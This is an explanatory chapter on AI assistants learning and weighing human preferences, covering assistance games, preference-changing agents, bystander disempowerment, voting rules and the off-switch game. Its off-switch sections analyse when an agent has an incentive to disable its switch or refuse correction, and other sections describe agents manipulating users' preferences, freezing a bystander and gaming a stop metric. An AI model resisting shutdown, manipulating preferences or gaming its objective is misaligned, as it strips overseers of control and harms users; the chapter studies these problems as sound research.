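Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a building task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, based on the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house. The person and the assistant both place and break blocks in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The team gains a point for each correct action and loses one for each incorrect action.

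PPO, the algorithm used to train the grid agents described earlier, did badly, and its best version built 7% of the house. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

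Their own method separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before the assistant chooses one. With the same simulated partner, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the partner's block actions from 200 to 158.

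Laidlaw and colleagues also compared it with assistants trained more like today's language-model assistants. One learned to predict what a builder would do next and acted only when it was confident. Another received further training to imitate an expert human assistant. The table shows average results with a more realistic simulated partner.

| Assistant | House completed | Partner's block actions | Built by the assistant |
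| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison somewhat favors the assistance game, because the imitating assistant learned from recordings of only nine sessions with an expert. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out the later stage of language-model training, in which people compare a system's responses, because it was hard to apply to single moves in the game.

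Sixteen people then built a house alone, with the imitating assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated the helpfulness of the imitating assistant at 1.7 out of 5, the assistance-game assistant at 3.1 and the expert human at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer block actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it broke the others in that row.

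The experiments also support the warning about human models. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of eight simulated partners, then tested every assistant with all eight. Two of the partners were nearly perfect builders that finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. The assistants trained with these two partners performed worst. The best assistants were trained with partners that combined imitation of real players with some planning, and one of these partners finished 44% of a house.

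The task still leaves out much of what makes people hard to help. The participants had a blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and it didn't change. The reward counted a correct block the same no matter who placed it. Someone who enjoyed building would have lost some of that enjoyment when the agent placed blocks, and the agent couldn't have learned this preference because θ didn't represent it.

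### Robots that adapt to a teammate's values

In the assistance game, the robot has no goals apart from the person's. In the experiments by Bhat and his co-authors, it has a reward of its own. A person searches 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, a robot adviser recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first, and the person decides. Using the armoured robot takes about 15 seconds, and meeting a gunman without it costs 5 points of health. Each side's reward is

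−w × (health lost) − (1 − w) × (time lost),

but the person's weight w may differ from the robot's.

The adviser estimates the person's w from her choices by the same kind of update as in the engineer example. Its human model assumes that the more she trusts it, the more likely she is to follow a recommendation whatever her own values are, so her choices reveal less about those values as her trust grows. Bhat and colleagues had 24 students complete three missions, each with a different adviser. One assumed that the student shared its values. Another learned the student's values to predict what she would do, but kept its own. The third, the adaptive adviser, adopted the values it learned.

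| Average result | Assumes shared values | Learns but keeps its own | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust, agreement and workload are statistically significant, but the difference in performance is not. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, a study with 12 participants, had also found that trust was highest in the adaptive adviser. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports two experiments with a total of 54 participants. When the adviser started from an estimate based on earlier participants, adapting to the individual did not appear to improve trust or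 performance. A good average estimate may therefore provide much of the benefit of learning each person's preferences, at least in a task with one weight to learn.

Participants trusted the adaptive adviser more, but their results were not clearly better. They had enough information to decide for themselves, and according to Bhat and colleagues, they made much the same choices with every adviser. The adaptive one mainly recommended what they were already going to do. This had the benefit of making the work less tiring, but an adviser that people trust because it agrees with them is of little use when they are wrong.

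Bhat and colleagues themselves doubt that a robot should always adopt its teammate's values, since nobody knows whether those values are the best ones for the task. In their simulations, a mismatch in values reduced trust in the robot only when the danger was high. An extremely cautious robot also lost the trust of an equally cautious person. The robot planned for possible dangers, but the person judged each recommendation by its outcome, and most precautions look like wasted time afterwards. The researchers suggest looking for a middle ground between full alignment and none. On a power grid, for instance, an agent could learn how an engineer likes proposals to be presented without adopting her view that checking for single failures is tedious.

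### When the agent changes what its partner wants

A fundamental problem for this approach is that θ can change, and the agent can cause the change. The planners described earlier influence what other drivers do, but an agent that works with someone for months can also influence what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual model so that an action can change a person's preferences as well as the state of the world. The designer then has to choose which version of the person's preferences the agent should satisfy.

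In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he doesn't want this and would rate it −100, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, a system judged by his ratings at each moment scores higher overall by showing him the theories from the third step on.

The same thing can happen to an engineer without any false information. The invented numbers below show how much she values each arrangement per shift, now and after five shifts in which the agent has taken over and she has lost confidence in her skills.

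| Her preferences | Agent shares the work | Agent takes over | No agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| After five shifts with little to do | 3 | 9 | 1 |

An agent that shares the work for N shifts scores 8N. One that takes over scores 2 in each of the first five shifts and 9 in each later one, for a total of 9N − 35, so taking over scores higher once N exceeds 35. An agent trained on its results over a month of 20 shifts would share, and one trained on its results over a year would take over. Both maximise only the engineer's satisfaction at each moment and give no weight to the team metric. At the end of the year, she would sincerely say she was happy with the agent.

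Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious weakness in each.

| What the agent maximises | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the preferences of that moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction by the person's final preferences | Rewards this even more, because earlier objections no longer count |
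| Satisfaction by her initial preferences | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Satisfaction by the preferences she would have had without the agent | Gives up on helping her to better ones, and can still lead to harmful influence |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on her preferences allowed | Often leaves the agent nothing to do |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Makes the agent less capable, and some influence works in one step |
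| Satisfaction by one set of preferences declared correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| Only what every possible version of her prefers to having no agent | Often leaves the agent nothing to do |

Using the initial preferences makes the agent share in the engineer's case, but it can also lead an agent to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An agent that follows his initial wish pushes him into that life and keeps him there after he comes to regret it. Shortening the period over which the agent plans doesn't reliably solve the problem either. It would protect the engineer, but clickbait gets clicks at once and does its harm later, so a system that plans over a shorter period has a stronger incentive to use it.

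The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy passes if every version of the person rates it at least as high as having no agent, and the agent may use any passing policy that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. For the engineer, always sharing passes, since 8 is more than 6 and 3 is more than 1. Always taking over fails, because she now values it at 2, which is less than 6. The agent could take over in up to a third of the shifts, at which point the average value by her present preferences would fall to 6. But if she now valued sharing at 5, any mix of sharing and taking over would average less than 6, so the only acceptable agent would be one that did nothing.

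Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every preference a person might come to have and what would cause it. They find no neat solution even then, so better inference alone can't solve the problem. Changing preferences also make inference harder. The guarantee by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allows preferences to change from round to round, but only on a schedule fixed in advance. They prove that learning has fundamental limits when the changes depend on the players' earlier interactions.

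Ruling out all influence would be a mistake, since a good training simulator may teach an engineer to enjoy difficult work that she used to avoid. A reasonable compromise for workplace agents is to ask people, before the agent arrives, which changes to their work and skills they would accept, and to compare their answers with what has happened a year later. This gives extra weight to their initial preferences, which has some of the drawbacks that Carroll and colleagues describe. But people would review the result and could decide that a change was for the better.

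### Little time to ask, and costly mistakes

Building a house in Minecraft takes many minutes, which gives the agent time to learn, and a misplaced block loses only one point. On a road or a power grid, the agent may see only one relevant action before it has to decide, and a mistake can injure someone. Suppose that acting on the right guess about a person's wishes is worth 1, acting on a wrong guess is worth -100, and a safe default such as waiting is worth 0. The agent should then act only if it is more than 99% sure. With evidence like the engineer's, which multiplies the odds by 4 each time, an agent that starts out 50% sure needs four consistent observations, but a car that meets a pedestrian for three seconds may get only one.

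If there is time for a question, asking is often better than guessing. Suppose a correct guess gains 1 and a wrong one loses 100. An agent that is 80% sure expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 100 = −19.2 from acting, but with a reliable answer it would gain 1, minus any loss from the delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends caution or human review when preferences are uncertain in safety-critical work. In its example, a network operator may not approve of a proposed change of route, so the system explains the trade-off and asks for confirmation.

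Each question also takes up the operator's attention, so the agent has to choose its questions well. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot asks about the aspects of a task that earlier teaching left unclear, and explains to the person what to pay attention to. In simulation, targeting the questions beat standard methods by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with people, the targeting and the explanations each helped the robot learn what participants wanted. More questions won't always settle what someone wants, though. *Vision* (2026) suggests that a personal assistant should recognise when someone has no single stable preference and stop trying to find one.

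The best time to learn a driver's or operator's preferences is usually before a decision is urgent. A car can learn over many ordinary trips how its passenger likes it to brake, and Bhat and colleagues cite research in which cars that kept adapting to their users' driving preferences gained more trust. A car that passes a cyclist only once has to rely on general information about cyclists, and should leave more room than it estimates that cyclist needs.

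When work is quiet, a grid agent can present an engineer with simulated faults and record which plans she rejects. Bhat's adviser learned from this kind of evidence, since it only made recommendations and the person was free to ignore them. The agent can learn from a rejected plan without changing anything on the grid. Approval is weaker evidence, because a tired engineer may accept a plan she hasn't properly checked. An agent that treats every approval as agreement will grow more confident about what she wants without good reason.

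## Whose preferences count when an agent affects several people?

An agent can learn exactly what its user wants and still make things worse for other people. A scheduling assistant that books the best meeting rooms for a manager leaves her colleagues with the worse ones. A self-driving car that saves its passenger a minute may do so by making a pedestrian wait. The designer has to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences. People may also have a reason to misstate their preferences once they know that the agent weighs them against other people's.

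People's preferences can still conflict when each person has their own agent. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood give an example in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. Two self-driving cars can each take the motorway, worth 6, or a beach road, worth 2. If both take the same route, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the beach road. Suppose the passengers value the routes just as their cars do. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If one car took the beach road instead, the passengers would get 8 between them rather than 6, but one of them would get only 2. Even though each car serves its passenger faithfully, someone still has to decide whether one passenger should accept the beach road for the sake of the higher total.

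### Measuring what a person can still do

To find out what a bystander loses, researchers need a measure that works even when nobody knows what she wanted. Empowerment is one such measure. It is the amount of influence that a person's own actions have on which future states come about, and its formal definition is the mutual information between her actions A and the later state S:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

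H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state before a person's action is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. Suppose a woman in a hospital hall is equally likely to walk in any of four directions, each leading to a different place. H(S) is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing which way she walks removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If a delivery robot then parks in the hall so that two of her moves lead to one place and the other two lead to another, only two equally likely places remain, and her empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.

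A person can also lose empowerment without losing access to any place. If a faulty robotic wheelchair took the woman to one of the four places at random, she could still end up in any of them, but her choices would not affect which one, so her empowerment would be zero. A measure that only counted the places she might reach would not detect this loss.

Some researchers use empowerment as an assistant's objective, because the assistant can then help someone without working out her goals. In *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner mention caregiving, where the aim may be a person's general independence rather than help with a particular task. But empowerment ignores what the options are worth to the person. A choice among four identical parking spaces and a choice among four careers both count as 2 bits. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving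 AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that the measure has no clear interpretation in terms of the goals a person can attain.

### An assistant that helps one person and hinders another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested what such an assistant does to a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which they revised in 2026. Their model contains a user, a bystander and an assistant. The two people are simulated and follow fixed rules, so only the assistant learns. At each step its reward is the user's empowerment, and the bystander's empowerment plays no part in its training. The researchers define the bystander's disempowerment as

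D = (bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant) − (bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant),

where both terms add up empowerment over a whole episode and later steps count slightly less. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

The study also proves a theorem about when this happens. Call an action a trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant's behaviour, it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Suppose that the trained assistant makes η more trade-offs over an episode than the reference assistant would, and that all other differences between the two assistants give the bystander at most ε. The trained assistant then disempowers the bystander if

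η × δ > ε.

In a made-up example, six extra trade-offs that each take at least half a bit from a bystander take at least 3 bits in total. If the assistant's other behaviour gives back at most 2 bits, the bystander loses at least 1 bit overall. This follows almost directly from the conditions, which already specify the losses and gains. But it shows that the harm depends on how often the assistant takes opportunities to gain at a bystander's expense, not on whether those opportunities exist.

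Yang and colleagues ran their experiments in Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds they built. Each world is a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each plan a path to a goal, earn a point on arrival and get a new goal elsewhere. A box in the way stops them. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In every layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach a goal. The table shows how often the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

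| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Both assistants in each row faced the same layouts, so differences within a row come from the objective. The objective made no significant difference when the assistant could move only adjacent boxes, but it made a large difference when the assistant could move any box. When the assistant that pursued the user's goal could freeze the bystander, it repeatedly did so as the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated those movements as noise that got in the user's way. The other assistant estimates the user's empowerment by assuming the bystander moves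 at random, so it has less to gain from freezing anyone.

A more capable assistant was sometimes less harmful. When the empowerment-maximising assistant could move any box, the rate at which it harmed the bystander fell from 56% to 31%, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user and relied less on those that hurt the bystander. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

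In another case, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box in place because the user never needed to go there. This counts as disempowerment in the study because an assistant acting at random would sometimes move the box. But the bystander was no worse off than with an assistant that did nothing. Whether failing to help a stranger counts as harming her therefore depends on which assistant is used for comparison.

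The range of 27% to 96% doesn't show how common the problem is outside these grids. The layout generator starts the user in a spot where boxes can trap it, so moving boxes matters from the first step. The definition also sets no minimum for D. If the study counted every fall in empowerment, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could appear to disempower it in about half the layouts by chance. In that case, the 96% rate would still be strong evidence of disempowerment, but rates near 50% would be much weaker evidence.

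The empowerment estimates are also rough. They vary only a person's first move and let everyone, including the assistant, move at random otherwise. They reflect how the assistant has arranged the boxes but largely don't capture how it would react to what the bystander does next. The simulated people don't adapt either. If a nurse's robot kept blocking a patient's way, the patient would complain or push it aside, or might stop going out. That last outcome would be worse, and a short simulation can't reveal it.

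Yang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Of the 106 layouts where the original assistant disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached more goals and the user fewer. The sum counts both people equally, but the researchers acknowledge that there is no correct answer to whose interests should have priority.

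### Four ways to combine preferences

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian with the right of way is waiting. Another driver follows close behind. The invented numbers below show how good each option is for each person, from 0 to 10.

| What the car does | Passenger | Pedestrian | Following driver | Sum | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its speed | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
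| Slows a little and goes first | 9 | 4 | 9 | 22 | 4 |
| Slows to a crawl and goes first | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Stops and lets her cross | 4 | 10 | 5 | 19 | 4 |

A car that maximises the total preference satisfaction of the passenger, the pedestrian and the following driver slows a little and goes first. A car that makes the outcome as good as possible for whoever is worst off slows to a crawl. If the three people vote for their favourite option, the passenger and the following driver outvote the pedestrian, and the car keeps its speed. If the pedestrian's right of way can't be traded against the others' preferences, the car has to stop.

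The sum depends on how the designer compares one person's points with another's. Doubling the pedestrian's points would make the car stop for her. The sum also depends on how many people are present. With four drivers behind the car instead of one, keeping its speed scores 50 and slowing a little scores 49, so the car passes the pedestrian without slowing. Protecting the worst-off avoids this, but it ignores everyone else's gains, however large. A vote requires no comparison of points, but it gives a mild preference the same weight as a matter of life and death. A right protects the pedestrian whatever the scores are, but it often leaves several options open, such as stopping gently or sharply, so the car needs another rule to choose.

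Designers can combine these rules. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that calculates each road user's risk as the probability of a collision times the expected harm. The harm depends on factors such as speed and mass, and never on a person's age or gender. The planner excludes any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path exists. It compares the remaining paths by a weighted combination of average risk, inequality of risk and the worst possible harm, together with comfort and progress. It also gives somewhat less weight to risks to people who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

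In 2,000 simulated scenarios, this planner put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk than a selfish planner did, while the car's own risk was similar. However, the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists from accidents that occurred in the simulation was about the same with both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

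The people involved may also face different risks from the same manoeuvre. If a car passes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its sensors may show plenty of room while the other driver has no idea it is coming. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) built a planner that estimates the risk from both perspectives, and compared three versions in 683 simulated scenarios. Compared with minimising only the car's risk, minimising everyone's combined risk raised the car's risk by 7.5–8.7% and lowered that of each other road user by 8.4–22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put too much risk on the car. The researchers set by hand how well other drivers could predict the car, and those drivers didn't react to it. Even so, the results suggest that a small increase in the car's risk can make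 other people considerably safer. The car's passenger bears that extra risk, and would have good reason to want a say in it.

Heitzig and Potham use a formula that lies between the sum and protection of the worst-off. They measure each person's power in bits, but base it on the goals she can attain. Someone who can be sure of attaining whichever of four goals she chooses has 2 bits. In its simplest form, the formula for combining the power of several people, I₁, I₂ and so on, is

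P = −log₂ (2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + …).

If two people have 2 bits each, P is 1. If one has 3 and the other has 1, their bits still add up to 4, but P falls to about 0.68. If one person drops from 2 bits to 1, no gain for the other can bring P back to 1. Used in a thermostat controller, the same formula could keep a comfortable average from masking a few overheated homes. Heitzig and Potham have so far worked it out only in theory. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) say only that such an objective might be safer than one based directly on people's utilities.

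### Why people might misstate what they want

All these rules require information about what people want or stand to lose, and people may have a reason to misreport it. Suppose three commuters share a car that sets its following gap to the average of their requests. They want gaps of 2, 3 and 4 seconds, so if they all ask for what they want, the car keeps a gap of 3 seconds. If the most cautious commuter asks for 7 instead, the average rises to the 4 seconds he wanted.

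*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game from one person to N people. Each person has a private reward, and the robot tries to maximise either the sum of their rewards or the lowest of them. Because the robot no longer shares any one person's reward, the game is no longer fully cooperative, and a person may gain by misleading the robot.

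A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits what a designer can do about this. If people's preferences can take any form and there are at least three possible outcomes, every rule that isn't a dictatorship will sometimes give someone a reason to act strategically. The same is true of rules that use chance, unless they are lotteries over dictatorial rules and rules with only two possible outcomes. There are exceptions when preferences have a simple shape. If each commuter likes a gap less the further it is from his ideal, the car can use the median request, which stays at 3 seconds whether the cautious commuter asks for 4 or 40.

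People can act out a false preference, so watching what they do doesn't solve the problem. Fickinger and colleagues had two simulated people walk across a small grid to show a robot which squares they liked. One of them liked two kinds of square almost equally. She did best with an honest route when the other person liked one of those two kinds, but with a misleading one when the other person liked only a third kind. A standard program found the misleading route quickly, so the difficulty of finding such a route offers little protection against cheating.

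A later paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), proposes that people show their preferences through work whose results they have to live with. Someone who exaggerates then does worse at her own work, and if that work matters enough to her compared with the robot's later actions, honesty is always her best choice. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to misreport falls from 1/3 to 1/9 when the vote itself has consequences as important to her as the result. An engineer who teaches a grid agent by running real shifts therefore has less reason to exaggerate than one who fills in a questionnaire. But this doesn't help bystanders, who usually have no chance to demonstrate their preferences.

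Even honest demonstrations can fail to show a robot which option has the highest total value. Fickinger and Critch's paper gives an example with three options, worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to the other. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it, so a robot that only watched their choices would have no reason to consider it.

Similar incentives exist when several people rate an AI system's answers to train it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one dishonest person among k raters can substantially distort what existing methods learn. They also find that any method that leaves nobody a reason to lie must perform k times worse than the best policy. Their own method, which uses a kind of median, removes most of the incentive to lie and approaches the best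 policy as the number of people and ratings grows, provided the data cover enough cases.

### A traffic light that takes votes

*Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) uses a voting rule in a simulation where an agent controls the traffic lights at the crossing of two one-way roads. The researchers first trained the agent to minimise the number of stops, since cars pollute most when they start moving again. It learned to give one road a permanent green light. This kept the number of stops low because each car on the other road stopped only once and then waited forever.

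Their remedy lets drivers vote. Every five seconds, the agent polls the cars approaching the crossing, and each driver votes for either fewer stops or shorter waits for everyone. One neural network rates the two possible actions, keeping or switching the lights, by their effect on stops, and another rates them by their effect on waiting times. Under majority voting, the agent follows only the network whose goal got more votes. Under proportional voting, it averages the two networks' ratings, weighted by each goal's share of the votes.

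Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of drivers want fewer stops and 40% want shorter waits.

| | Keep the lights | Switch the lights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating by the stops network | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Rating by the waiting network | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Proportional average | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Majority voting keeps the lights as they are, but proportional voting switches them because the minority has much more at stake and the majority loses little.

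Korecki and colleagues ran each method 100 times at six levels of traffic, with preferences split evenly among the drivers. Both voting methods avoided the endless red light and gave reasonable results for stops and waiting times, although neither did as well on either objective as the agent specialised in it. Proportional voting did better than majority voting at four of the six levels and equally well at another. In the heaviest traffic, it led to fewer stops but longer waits. But in light traffic, an agent trained on a fixed formula that multiplied the two objectives did better than proportional voting on both. Voting was therefore most useful when the road was crowded and the two objectives conflicted more.

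The simulated drivers voted honestly, and with only two options they had no reason not to. A third option, such as priority for buses, would bring back the incentive to misreport their preferences. Pedestrians had no vote because the simulation didn't include any. The designers of a real system would have to decide whether pedestrians get a vote, and whether a bus with forty passengers gets the same say as a car with one.

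### Who should choose the rule?

Some researchers treat the choice of rule as a technical problem. A self-driving car has a fraction of a second to act, so it needs some rule, and engineers can test an explicit rule more easily than one implicit in a reward. Heitzig and Potham, who take this approach most carefully, list properties that a rule should have, such as treating people alike and counting a transfer of power from a stronger person to a weaker one as an improvement. They then work out which formulas have these properties. Anyone who dislikes the result can look for the property that produced it and dispute that property.

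Others hold that the choice needs political or legal authority. Korecki and colleagues warn that when designers fix many incomparable objectives in advance, this can amount to "a sort of algorithmic dictatorship". They would like people to choose democratically which objectives go on the ballot. Geisslinger and colleagues want a consensus among all road users to set the weights in their planner and its maximum acceptable risk. They also cite research finding that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them at all costs. A carmaker that follows its customers' wishes will therefore tend to put more risk on pedestrians.

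Mathematics can show what follows from a set of principles, but not whether the principles are right. For example, someone who believes that people are entitled to whatever power they have earned would reject Heitzig and Potham's preference for equality. The designers of ethical planners also have disagreements that more engineering won't settle. Tolksdorf and colleagues note that critics said Geisslinger's planner took some ethical principles out of context and combined principles that can conflict.

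Political decisions also have weaknesses. Legislators can't set a weight for every situation, and a majority can outvote the people most at risk, as the passenger and the driver did at the crossing. But public authorities already make coarse decisions of this kind. As Geisslinger and colleagues point out, they weigh risk against the flow of traffic when they set a speed limit. Right-of-way rules also determine who has to wait. The law could reasonably set such claims, along with the highest risk an agent may impose on anyone, and let engineers weigh the smaller interests that remain. Companies could then decide how smoothly their cars brake for passengers, but they would have to publish any weights that affect people outside the car and accept limits on them.

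## When does human override protect people?

Even a carefully chosen rule for weighing people's interests will sometimes lead an agent to the wrong action. Designers and lawmakers therefore want people to have an override, the power to stop, correct or refuse what an agent does. An override protects people only if the agent leaves it working and people use it well. A simple game shows when an agent has a reason to accept an override, and experiments with drivers and operators show how well people use one.

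### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that is trying to do what is best for a person but doesn't know whether a particular action would help her. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0.

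| Robot's choice | If the action helps (60%) | If it harms (40%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a perfect judge decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth the most because a perfect judge stops only the harmful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always decides in her own interest, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the action could either help or harm.

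Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Waiting earns the robot more on average than the 2 points for acting as long as the person's error rate e is below 0.4. If the delay also loses c points, the limit falls to 0.4 − c/10. With a loss of 3 points, the person has to be right more than 90% of the time for waiting to be better, and with a loss of 4 points, the robot gains nothing by waiting even if the person is always right.

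The robot's confidence matters just as much. If it gives the action a probability p of helping, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. When p is at least 0.5, waiting is better only if

e < 1 − p,

so the robot gains by deferring only to someone who is wrong less often than it expects to be itself. At p = 0.99, the person has to be wrong less than once in 100 decisions. At p = 1, any chance of error makes waiting worse than acting. A robot that is certain of its objective therefore has no incentive to defer to a fallible person, even if its certainty is mistaken. An agent trained to maximise a fixed reward, like the grid agents described earlier, has no doubts about that reward and so is in much the same position.

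A robot would sometimes be right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Such a robot is easy to correct but less useful, and this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

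For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the incentive to wait as

Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is how quickly, on average, the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she presses the switch at random, S is zero and the robot does better by ignoring her. Uncertainty therefore makes a robot accept correction only if it expects her decisions to reflect the action's value.

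A designer shouldn't rely on the agent's incentive to accept human override alone in a car or on a power grid, because that incentive disappears when the agent becomes overconfident, which is when people most need to stop it. Where possible, the off switch should work regardless of what the agent calculates. The same calculations are still useful to the designer because they show how good the person's decisions must be for the override to improve results.

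### Three assumptions that can fail

In the game, switching off is harmless and has a value of 0. But a car that stops in a freeway lane can cause a crash, and a grid agent that stops halfway through a switching plan may leave the grid in a bad state. If stopping has a value of s instead, the average with a perfect judge is 6 + 0.4s. When s = −10, stopping is as bad as letting a harmful action go ahead, so the average is 2 and the override adds nothing. Designers therefore have to build a safe way to stop before they can expect an override to help.

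The original game also assumes that the robot knows nothing about the situation that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and proves that an agent may then have an incentive to disable its switch even when the person is perfectly rational. Suppose an engineer knows only that a switching action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 points. She rightly refuses it. If the agent has a sensor reading showing that the value is +10, deferring to her forgoes 10 points. An agent could reason the same way when its sensor is faulty, which is a good reason to show her the reading.

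Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error as most common when little is at stake. The person allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 5, she is wrong 45% of the time when the action is worth 1 or −1, but only 12% of the time when it is worth 10 or −10. Real supervisors may not follow this pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that people can also go wrong because they can't process information fast enough, and a dangerous situation on the road often leaves them very little time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps and lets the person choose whether to oversee at all, whereas in the original game she always pays attention.

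### How well people supervise

Some cars drive themselves under certain conditions but require the driver to take over when the car signals. Until then, the driver may be watching a video. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes how drivers who do other things can fall "out of the loop", becoming less aware of surrounding traffic and slower to respond.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis it cites, of 520 takeover cases from the literature, the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. Most distributions had a long tail of drivers who took much longer than average. In another experiment, young drivers with no other task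 took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

Experimenters commonly give distracted drivers 7 seconds between the request to take over and the point where the car can no longer cope. At 120 kilometres per hour, the car covers 233 metres in that time. Liang and colleagues cite findings that 7 seconds leaves drivers with a poor grasp of the situation and may be too short for most of them in real traffic. The studies they compare recommend 5 to 15 seconds.

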